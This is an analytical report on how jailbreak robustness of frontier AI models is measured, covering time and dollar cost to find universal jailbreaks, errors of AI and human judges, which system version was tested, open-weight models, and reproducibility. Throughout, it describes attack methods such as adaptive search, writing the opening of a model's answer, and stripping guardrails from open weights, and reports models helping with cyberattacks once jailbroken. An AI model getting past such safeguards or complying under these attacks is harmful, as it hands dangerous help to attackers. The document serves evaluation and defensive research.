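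The institute took a similar time in April 2026, when it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version held up, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the system before those updates.

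Jailbreak times of seven hours in 2025 and six hours in 2026 do not show that safeguards had stopped improving, because the targets and possibly the subject areas differed, and the attackers had better tools. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that, according to its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Time to jailbreak measures how well a defence holds up against the attack methods available at the time. To measure progress in the defences alone, a tester would have to attack old and new models with the same tools.

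The times also come from an unusually experienced team. Davies' team had been breaking safeguards for two years and had worked with most of the leading developers. A competent criminal might need weeks to do what took them six hours, and many people would never succeed. But the hours measure how long it takes to discover a jailbreak, and using one takes far less skill. If someone posts a working technique online, a beginner may need only the 10 minutes that the institute needed to jailbreak the older model Davies described.

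### Dollars to a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures effort in money. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four models with attacks assembled from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. The team tried 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations. For each model, they counted the attacks that met FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak and estimated the cost of finding one by random search.

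| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost depends mainly on how rare working attacks are. A random search would need about 16 draws on average to find one for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that resisted the attacks, the dollar figure is only a statistical lower limit, and they may have no universal jailbreak of this kind.

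These costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and uses it without much thought. They exclude the work of building the toolkit, so a beginner without it would find the task harder than $58 suggests. A skilled attacker would find it much easier. Of the expert's attacks, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the expert had not tailored them to either model. One or two tries would therefore usually be enough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. FAR.AI also sent several hundred thousand prompts during its tests. An ordinary customer who sent even a small fraction of that number, all about weapons and cyberattacks, might well lose their account, and the estimate does not appear to include this risk.

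The ranking of models is more reliable than the dollar estimates. Random search and expert choice put the models in the same order and gave similar rankings of which combinations of model and domain were weakest (a rank correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more efficiently, rather than finding new kinds of weakness. Other ways of calculating the cost changed the dollar amounts but not the order.

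### What a failed search shows

The more likely a search is to find a jailbreak if one exists, the more its failure suggests that there isn't one. Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a universal jailbreak. If a search would find an existing one 80% of the time, its failure should lower the reader's estimate to 17%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

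FAR.AI's test does well by this standard, at least for one class of attack. It found dozens of universal jailbreaks among random combinations tried against Grok 4.5, so it can detect that sort of weakness. It found none in the same number of tries against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good evidence that those models were more robust to ready-made attacks. Some such attacks could still work, because zero successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Among more than 100 million combinations, that could mean hundreds of thousands of working attacks.

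FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next try, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to fail. The omission therefore matters most for the two models that resisted the attacks FAR.AI did run.

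*A red team study of Anthropic Fable 5, Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories. Fixed attacks that disguise the request almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive search got past Fable 5 on 6.1% of the requests (nearly 480) and past Opus 4.8 on 11.5%. These results are consistent with FAR.AI's, because an adaptive search can succeed on many individual requests without finding one technique that works on most of them.

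In a larger search that Anthropic reported in January 2026, its testers found no universal jailbreak of its newest defences in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, although CNAS points out that they did find narrow ones. If future attackers have the same skills and methods as the testers, the rate of finding universal jailbreaks is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about one per 570 hours. This result is strong for a small group of attackers but weaker for a public product, because a thousand equally skilled people working ten hours each could still find as many as 18.

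The assumption about methods is less reliable than the arithmetic. One month later, the UK institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which CNAS describes as the strongest approach so far and the start of an era of easier jailbreak discovery. Anthropic's 1,700 hours of testing had measured how well its defences withstood the methods its testers used. More hours with those methods could not have shown how well the defences would withstand a technique that nobody had yet published.

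In a more recent example, FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July and found no universal jailbreak. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he had little reason to discredit its test. The jailbreak may be one that the UK institute found before the model's release. Penligent, a security vendor, reports in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, its account of OpenAI's system card, that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

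OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and put mitigations in place, so the model that FAR.AI tested probably resisted them. FAR.AI also used fixed combinations of mostly public techniques, while the institute's experts could keep adjusting their approach. The two results can both be correct, but they lead to different expectations about whether the next determined team would succeed. If expert testers succeed in every round, they would probably succeed again, even if every attack known on release day has stopped working.

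The amount of effort can also mislead when methods differ, because an hour of machine search can't be added to or compared with an hour of expert work. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This may have removed many weaknesses that less expert attackers would have found, but the institute's experts still needed only hours for some of their jailbreaks.

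### "No universal jailbreak" of Fable 5

Two accounts of Anthropic's Fable 5 at its release in June 2026 seem to conflict. PureSource News reported that a bug bounty programme had spent over 1,000 hours on the model's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, and that external security organisations hadn't found one either. CNAS, citing the model's system card, writes that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

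Both accounts can be true if the institute's jailbreak was not universal. CNAS calls the institute's GPT-5.5 jailbreak universal but doesn't use the word for the Fable 5 one. But a technique that carries over from single questions to long agentic tasks sounds fairly general and might count as universal under FAR.AI's single-domain rule. The two accounts may also concern different people. The system card covers the institute's tests separately from the bug bounty, so the 1,000 hours presumably don't include the institute's work. Anthropic may also have fixed the problem before launch.

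Whichever explanation is right, the bounty result is evidence about what capable freelancers can do when a company pays them to find flaws, and the institute's result is evidence about what a top team can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) sums up the evidence by calling its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. That fairly describes the bounty hunters' experience, but it is harder to reconcile with a jailbreak that took the institute hours. A reader who saw only the statement about universal jailbreaks would not have expected the institute's result.

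FAR.AI's later finding of no universal jailbreaks is evidence about the repaired system and can't show how robust the June version was. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the model returned on 1 July, with the jailbreak behind the US government's restrictions addressed. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks after that.

Public statements that nobody has found a jailbreak are also incomplete. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms cover even flaws that the company has already fixed. Researchers who find a jailbreak may therefore be unable to say so. The developers also decide how serious each report is, often by unpublished rules, so they could announce that nobody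 found a jailbreak even when participants had reported many flaws.

Anthropic also changed its wording for the next version, Fable 5.1, writing that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". That claim would still be true if testers had found several jailbreaks that the company rated below critical, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

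## How an answer is judged harmful

People, fixed rules and AI models all make mistakes when judging whether an answer is harmful. These mistakes matter most for the best-defended models, because harmless answers wrongly judged harmful can easily outnumber the few jailbreaks that succeed.

### What a judge can score

A response helps an attacker only if it isn't a refusal, addresses the request, and is correct and specific enough to use. Asked for malware, a model might give a history of computer viruses, which doesn't address the request, or write a program that doesn't run. A judge that checks only for refusals would count both as successful jailbreaks.

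*StrongREJECT*, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, was an early attempt to grade answers better. Its automated grader gives refusals a zero and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) credits the benchmark with showing that many jailbreaks with high success rates are "empty", meaning the model stops refusing but produces little real content. The grader doesn't test correctness either, since a convincing answer can still be wrong.

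Timm and colleagues use three graders, all running on the same small model. One rates how fully the answer complies, another rates how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and the third checks it against a list of harmful details. An answer has to pass all three. To make each list, they jailbroke an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, collected ten answers to the request, and extracted the key information from those that complied. The third grader therefore measures how much an answer overlaps with DeepSeek's answers, and would give a model credit for repeating DeepSeek's mistakes.

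Some answers are hard to classify even when the judge reads them carefully. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model with its biological classifiers switched off sometimes replaced the dangerous input in a request with a harmless one and then helped with the rest. SecureBio warns that this help could transfer to dangerous inputs. A judge that looks for refusals would probably count such an answer as a success for the attacker, while one that looks for the exact content requested might not.

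### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a program that searches the answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts a success if it finds none. It always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it counts gibberish as a success and misses answers in which the model apologises and then complies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) examined a sample of answers that AI judges had unanimously marked as harmful. About a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language, and most of those went on to supply what the attacker wanted. A person who skims only the first lines would also miss the harmful content.

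Most researchers now use AI models as judges. Some train a classifier on labelled examples, and others give a general chat model a set of instructions. Both kinds of judge can take the whole answer into account, but they may react to its style more than its content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that AI judges rely more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge. Chouldechova and colleagues report that the classifier Huang's team trained for their jailbreak study marked some answers as harmful even though they contained only technical markers, such as the end-of-text marker. The team had to filter these answers out.

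Testers also combine several AI models into a panel so that one model's quirks don't decide the result. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of three for SecureBio's biology benchmark. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the benchmark's 542 requests. Models should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144. Three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rather than the specialists, vote on whether an answer contains the specific information the user asked for. A partial answer or one full of warnings counts as compliance, and generic information counts as a refusal.

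The panel reached consensus on about 96% of the answers it graded. Without any jailbreak, refusal rates on the 398 dangerous requests ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a gap far too wide for grading errors to explain. Marshall and colleagues did not grade the answers for accuracy, and they describe the results as an upper bound on the information a user could get.

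Specialists are the best judges of whether a technical answer is correct, but they are scarce and slow. SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-6.2 Astra and also had its own virologists question the model by hand. Specialists also disagree with one another. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), two cybersecurity PhD students independently labelled 300 conversations, and their agreement was 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

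Human labels can be wrong too. Timm and colleagues' graders disagreed with labels from the team's own red-teamers on 84 of 600 answers. The team relabelled those 84 without looking at the earlier verdicts and reversed 18 of the human labels.

### How a judge's errors change the score

Let α again be the true success rate. The judge's hit rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful answers it marks as harmful. Its false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless answers it marks as harmful.

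The judge correctly flags TPR × α of all answers. The remaining 1 − α are harmless, and it wrongly flags FPR × (1 − α). A tester who takes one answer per request should therefore expect

score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can give two equally safe systems different scores even when it is equally accurate on both. In their example, attacks on each system actually succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The first system scores 46% and the second 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

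| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 46% |
| Second system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 60% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose work Chouldechova and colleagues cite, found that both their rule-based judge and their GPT-4 judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones. The judges rarely made that mistake with other models, so a ranking would have made Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was. The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Jailbreaks that confuse a model with strings of nonsense may make it hallucinate, and common judges tend to mistake some hallucinated answers for harmful ones.

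If the tester knows both error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the first system this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for the second (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5.

The correction is easy to calculate but requires a lot of human-labeled data. The labeled sample has to include answers the judge didn't flag, or the tester can't estimate the hit rate. Each model and type of attack needs its own sample, since the error rates may differ. The formula also assumes one answer per request, so it doesn't fit a best-of-K test.

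Gao and Schwinn and colleagues suggest a simpler correction, multiplying the score by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed. It also works only if the precision was measured on a similar mix of harmful and harmless answers. A judge that is right about most of its flags on a weak model may be wrong about most of them on a strong one, because a strong model produces few harmful answers.

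### Error rates measured against human labels

Several teams have compared AI judges with people. Gao tested four judges on the same 596 answers, each labelled by three annotators, and reported each judge's precision and the share of harmful answers it caught. The table below gives false-alarm rates for those judges, calculated from his figures. The last two columns use the formula to show the score each judge would give if the true success rate were 50% or 1%.

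| Judge | Human labellers | Harmful answers missed | False alarms | Score if truth is 50% | Score if truth is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in *ATTCK-R* | Two cybersecurity PhD students | 15% | 12% | 49% | 13% |
| Three graders of Timm and colleagues | Five red-teamers | 24% | 2% | 39% | 3% |
| HarmBench classifier (Gao) | Three annotators per answer | 3% | 16% | 57% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Gao) | Same | 35% | 13% | 39% | 13% |
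| Qwen2.5-7B (Gao) | Same | 83% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Gao) | Same | 94% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of model or attack. The annotators considered about 45% of Gao's 596 answers harmful. His four judges would have given the same answers success rates of 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%. The two Qwen judges are close to the truth in the last column only because they flag almost nothing. The three chat models were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so frontier models may do much better. But *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports that the success rates from two newly released judges differed by about 30% for the same two models.

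Only the first row of the table compares a judge with specialists in the field. Even there, the students labelled whether an answer violated a policy and how severely, so the error rates don't show how well the judge recognises correct technical help.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which answers it judges. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the annotators on 90% of Gao's answers. Schwinn and colleagues tested the same classifier and three other open judges against 6,642 human labels. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better on average than the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right about only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests.

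The tests differ mainly in difficulty. Schwinn's team labelled only answers that a *StrongREJECT* grader had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. Their result means that a second judge of this kind adds little once a first has flagged an answer, and the flagged answers determine the success rate. It doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all answers in an ordinary test.

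### Why well-defended models are hardest to score

Consider a judge that is better than most of those in the table, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. If attacks on a model truly succeed 1% of the time, the expected score is

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 ≈ 3.9%.

If 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge flags nine of them along with about 30 of the 990 harmless ones, the measured success rate is about 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate of 1%. About three quarters of the answers counted as successes are harmless.

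False alarms also hide differences between good models. With the same judge, a model that truly fails 2% of the time would score 4.7%. It fails twice as often as the first model, but its score is only about a fifth higher.

The correction is much less useful here because it depends on knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. If the tester thinks that rate is 2% when it is really 3%, the corrected estimate is 2.1%, twice the true figure. If the tester thinks it is 4%, the estimate is below zero. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 3% to within half a percentage point would take about 4,500 harmless answers with reliable human labels. Having people check every answer the judge flags is usually easier, and in this example means reading 39 answers instead of 4,500. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harmful answers that the judge missed.

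Timm and colleagues encountered this problem when they checked 100 answers that GPT-5.5 gave under attack. The AI judge flagged two answers as successful attacks, and human red-teamers initially marked five others. After a blind recheck, none of the seven counted, so the final success rate was zero.

This had little effect on their ranking, because a few false alarms can't raise a useless attack's score above their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. Misses are a bigger concern, because with the error rates in the table, an attack that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not qualify. In biology, where the graders missed a third of the successes, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%.

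The graders' misses may be part of the reason the four ranked models had no universal jailbreaks in biology, but they are probably not the main reason. All four services blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer. The graders had also accepted ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3, so they presumably miss less when an attack produces full answers. Their error rates are rough because, for the two models that broke most easily, the team chose about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers to label, which is not the mix an ordinary test produces.

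### Five judges and 7,826 harmful requests

In Franco's study of Anthropic's models, first published in June 2026, one AI model scored each answer during the attacks, and the attacking software used those scores to choose what to try next. A later revision, which added Fable 5.1, sent every answer that this scorer had flagged as an apparent success to five models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of the five rated it as harmful. Of 6,840 flagged answers, 3,217 (47%) met this threshold.

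The share of flags that the panel upheld varied widely between attacks. On Opus 4.8, it upheld 54% of the flags from an attack that explores many versions of a prompt in parallel branches, but only 15.5% of those from an attack that keeps rewriting a prompt after each refusal. After the panel's review, the branching attack had a success rate of 8.5% and the rewriting attack 7.7%. These figures imply that the first scorer had flagged about 16% of the branching attack's attempts and 49% of the rewriting attack's. A tester who relied on that scorer would have concluded that the rewriting attack was three times as effective.

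The rewriting attack had up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams and stopped when the scorer reported a success, so it had many chances to find an answer that the scorer wrongly marked as a success. Schwinn and colleagues observed the same problem on a small Google model. An attack that generates many answers had the highest success rate of those they compared before they corrected for the judge's precision, and the lowest after. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

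Changing the panel also changed the results. The first version of Franco's study used three judges, one of which approved at least 99% of the answers it reviewed and so effectively decided the vote. With the new panel, the strongest attack's success rate fell from 6.1% to 5.0% for Fable 5 and from 11.5% to 8.5% for Opus 4.8.

Franco kept every judge's verdict, so readers can see how much the voting rule matters. These are the success rates for the two types of attack that he ran on all three models:

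| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 2 | 9.9% | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| At least 3 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model under every rule, so that finding is fairly secure. Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is the easiest to break depends on the rule. The absolute rates are much less certain, since the rate for Opus 4.8 is more than seven times higher in the top row than in the bottom row.

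Much of the drop in the last row comes from one judge. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% of the flagged answers as harmful, while the other four judges rated 58% to 67% as harmful. Those four agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of answers, but Gemini agreed with them on only 53% to 59%. Either Gemini misses many harmful answers or the other four all tend to rate harmless answers as harmful, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

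Agreement among judges is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of five judges wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers. At least four of them will wrongly flag the same harmless answer about once in 2,000 times if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they all make the same errors. Schwinn and colleagues found that real judges were close to the second case. For some requests, their judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. The 96% consensus on BioTIER likewise shows that its graders apply the instructions similarly, which is evidence of reliability more than of validity.

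Franco read a small sample of the confirmed successes and found no systematic over-counting, but the sample came from the unanimous verdicts, which even Gemini had accepted. It doesn't show whether the panel over-counted the answers on which Gemini disagreed with the other four, and those make up more than half of the confirmed successes. The panel also was not given the answers that the first scorer had not flagged, so it could not recover any successes the scorer missed, and Franco therefore calls his rates lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if the panel wrongly confirmed fewer answers than the scorer missed, and nobody has checked either number on a large sample.

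## What system was tested and whether others can check the result

However accurately a tester's collected answers are judged, they depend on which version of the model the tester used. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is what people use once a company has added an interface, safety filters and so on. A jailbreak that works on one system may fail on another built on the same model, but news reports usually give only the model's name.

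### Versions of one model

The versions that testers use differ mainly in which safeguards are running. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* defines "railfree" models, which are at one extreme, as having neither system-level guardrails nor any learned tendency to refuse.

| Version | Trained to refuse? | Classifiers running? | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree, or "helpful-only" | No | No | The developer and a few outside testers |
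| Classifiers off | Yes | No | Some outside testers, possibly trusted customers |
| Production | Yes | Yes, if the developer has any | The public |
| Downloaded open-weight copy | Yes, until a user removes the training | Only if a user adds them | Anyone with the hardware |

The public version also comes in more than one form. In a consumer app, a person types messages and the company controls the rest. Programmers use the same model through an API (application programming interface), where they can usually write the system message (a set of standing instructions) and sometimes the opening words of the model's answer. These controls give an attacker more options. FAR.AI used three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its *Security Stress Test*, and only one of them worked through an ordinary message alone. A tester using an app could probably not have used the other two.

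A model can perform much worse on its own than with the safeguards around it. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. These figures appear to describe the models' trained refusals, since OpenAI presents them as evidence of better training. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI and FAR.AI used different requests and attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but Sol's classifiers probably stopped much of what the model would have answered.

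Outside testers often can't tell which safeguard blocked a request. Hurel and colleagues use "black-box access" to mean that a tester can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights and development documents. A black-box tester who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or a classifier, and so can't predict what would happen if one of the two failed.

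### Safeguards that act later

Most outside tests measure only real-time blocking, which is whether the system stops an answer before the user sees it. For example, FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its team had bypassed "all real-time safeguards" on GPT-5 before the model's release. OpenAI fixed the flaw before deployment. FAR.AI's claim does not cover the slower checks that OpenAI runs on past conversations.

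Those checks could matter a lot against someone who needs extensive help. Suppose a company's later review catches 5% of dangerous sessions and closes the account each time. Someone who needs 40 sessions then has a 0.95^40 ≈ 13% chance of finishing on a single account, though they could weaken the protection by opening new ones. A real-time test would give the same score with or without the review, so its score doesn't measure how much the review helps.

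A tester's account can also affect the result, because OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of questions about pathogens from one account might well trigger that flag, and would then be testing a stricter model than a new customer gets. If OpenAI exempts the researcher's account, the model tested would be less strict than the one a persistent attacker would face once flagged. Testers could help readers by stating what kind of account they used and whether the developer had exempted it from any checks.

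### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

In autumn 2026, SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one trained network but had different safeguards. It gave each version the same dangerous task: getting past the screening that companies that make DNA to order use to detect dangerous sequences.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Screening-evasion requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
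| Biological classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biological classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Production safeguards (three versions) | 100% |

OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October. Four days later, SecureBio delivered preliminary findings, including the 2.1% figure. That figure was surprising because earlier pre-release models had refused every request on this task with their classifiers off. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November and released the model on 17 November.

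The results for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, describe three different systems. One refused only 2% of requests to evade DNA screening, another refused all of them, and the railfree version scored 69.8% at evading the screening. A journalist could truthfully have attributed any of these results to the new model, and readers would think the three accounts conflicted.

The production result is the relevant one for an ordinary member of the public. SecureBio says the version without classifiers also matters, because an attacker may find a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. In both cases, the model's own refusals are the main remaining real-time defence.

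Some invented numbers show how much a second layer can add. Suppose an attack gets past the classifiers 5% of the time. If the model then refuses 95% of what reaches it, and the two layers fail independently, the attack succeeds on

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of requests. If the model refuses only 2.1%, the attack succeeds on

0.05 × 0.979 ≈ 4.9%,

or about 20 times as many. In practice the layers won't be fully independent, because a disguise that fools a classifier may also fool the model, so the benefit is likely to be smaller. But a tester who saw only the production version would have recorded 100% before and after the repair, and would have missed the problem entirely.

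It is less clear how extensive the repair was. SecureBio checked it with the same benchmark that had exposed the flaw, so the 100% could reflect a general improvement or one specific to this task. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, in which the company discloses that it adjusted the model's refusal boundaries after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. That adjustment may be the same repair. If OpenAI made it by changing a setting rather than retraining the model, the company could change the setting again after release.

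The 100% figures also come from a refusal benchmark, in which no attacker tried different jailbreaks until one worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's tests too, but complied with nearly all of them under attack. GPT-6.2 Astra has far stronger safeguards, but SecureBio's figures don't measure how well those safeguards withstand a determined attacker.

Other third-party tests are run with safeguards off to measure what the model can do. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the API's biological filtering was off throughout. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers models with their cyber safeguards disabled and warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. Such tests help estimate how bad a complete failure of the safeguards would be, but a model's success in them is not a jailbreak.

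Pre-release testers also have to trust the developer to tell them which version will be released. OpenAI provided several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol (copies saved at different points in training), and SecureBio published results for one "that was stated to be the representative launch candidate". An outsider with black-box access has no direct way to confirm that customers later got that checkpoint.

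### Open-weight models

A jailbreak score is weak evidence about the safety of an open-weight model, because someone who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, discusses "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models with their guardrails removed. Further training can also weaken safeguards, as FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) reported for a DeepSeek model and for models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers train through their own services. Those three companies restricted what data customers could use and can close the service, but DeepSeek has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release.

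FAR.AI's jailbreak tests of two open-weight models show how misleading a refusal rate can be, even when the weights are unchanged. In May 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but three attacks got past its safeguards. FAR.AI estimated that the attacker needed about 15 minutes for a public jailbreak carried over from the model's predecessor, 45 minutes for the second attack and two and a half hours for the third. DeepSeek could block the known jailbreak text on its own service, but copies already downloaded will stay vulnerable.

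Six months later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the testers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks, and the model refused none of the hacking tasks, even without a jailbreak. This result probably differs from FAR.AI's 0.3% because FAR.AI's requests were openly harmful, while a hacking exercise on a test network looks much like a security professional's work. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, seems to have had the same gap, since NIST found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits as an agent. Someone who wants help with hacking may therefore not have to get past any safeguard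 if they don't announce a criminal purpose.

Jailbreak scores for open-weight models are still somewhat useful because the largest models are hard to run privately. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model has the same base as its predecessor, which had 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many would-be attackers will therefore depend on a company that hosts the model, and that company's safeguards can slow them down. But attackers can choose among hosts, and any host could run an altered copy, so the score for Moonshot's own service covers only one way they could use the model.

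The model's abilities with its safeguards removed are a better guide to the risk. Moonshot seems to have taken this view. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. People with the weights can try to train a removed ability back in, but that is harder than bypassing safeguards on an ability the model still has. AISI nevertheless found that the released model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three of its networks. This shows that the model kept a lot of its hacking ability, though not how much Moonshot removed.

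### What gets in the way of repeating a test

To repeat a test exactly, an outsider needs a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this is often difficult. Even with all three, the results will vary because model outputs are partly random.

The size of that variation depends on how uncertain each answer is. If a model either always or never complies with each request, two runs will agree perfectly. Variation is greatest when every request has a 50% chance of success. In that case, two runs of the same 50 requests, with one answer each, could easily differ by up to about 20 percentage points through luck. With 398 requests, the number of dangerous ones in SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, the figure is about seven points.

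Silent updates can cause larger changes. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers repeated runs of the benchmark on models whose names stayed the same. The share of dangerous requests that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 46% to 74% (about 111 requests). Grok 4.7's refusals fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. The share of harmless questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% in a week, while it still refused nearly all the dangerous ones. These changes are all too large to be due to chance, even in the worst case.

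SecureBio found that the changes came from the safeguards around the models. Gemini, for example, had originally refused in ordinary text, but in the later run the API's classifiers blocked nearly all the requests that were refused. Google had apparently added or tightened a safeguard without changing the model's name. Anyone who tried to check the 46% after that would have got a very different figure, and might have wrongly concluded that SecureBio had made a mistake. A score for a hosted model therefore needs a date, because it soon stops describing the current system.

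Testers also withhold prompts, often for good reasons. If an outsider then writes a similar jailbreak and it fails, the developer may have fixed the flaw, the outsider may be less skilled, or the original finding may have been wrong. Without the original prompt, the outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right.

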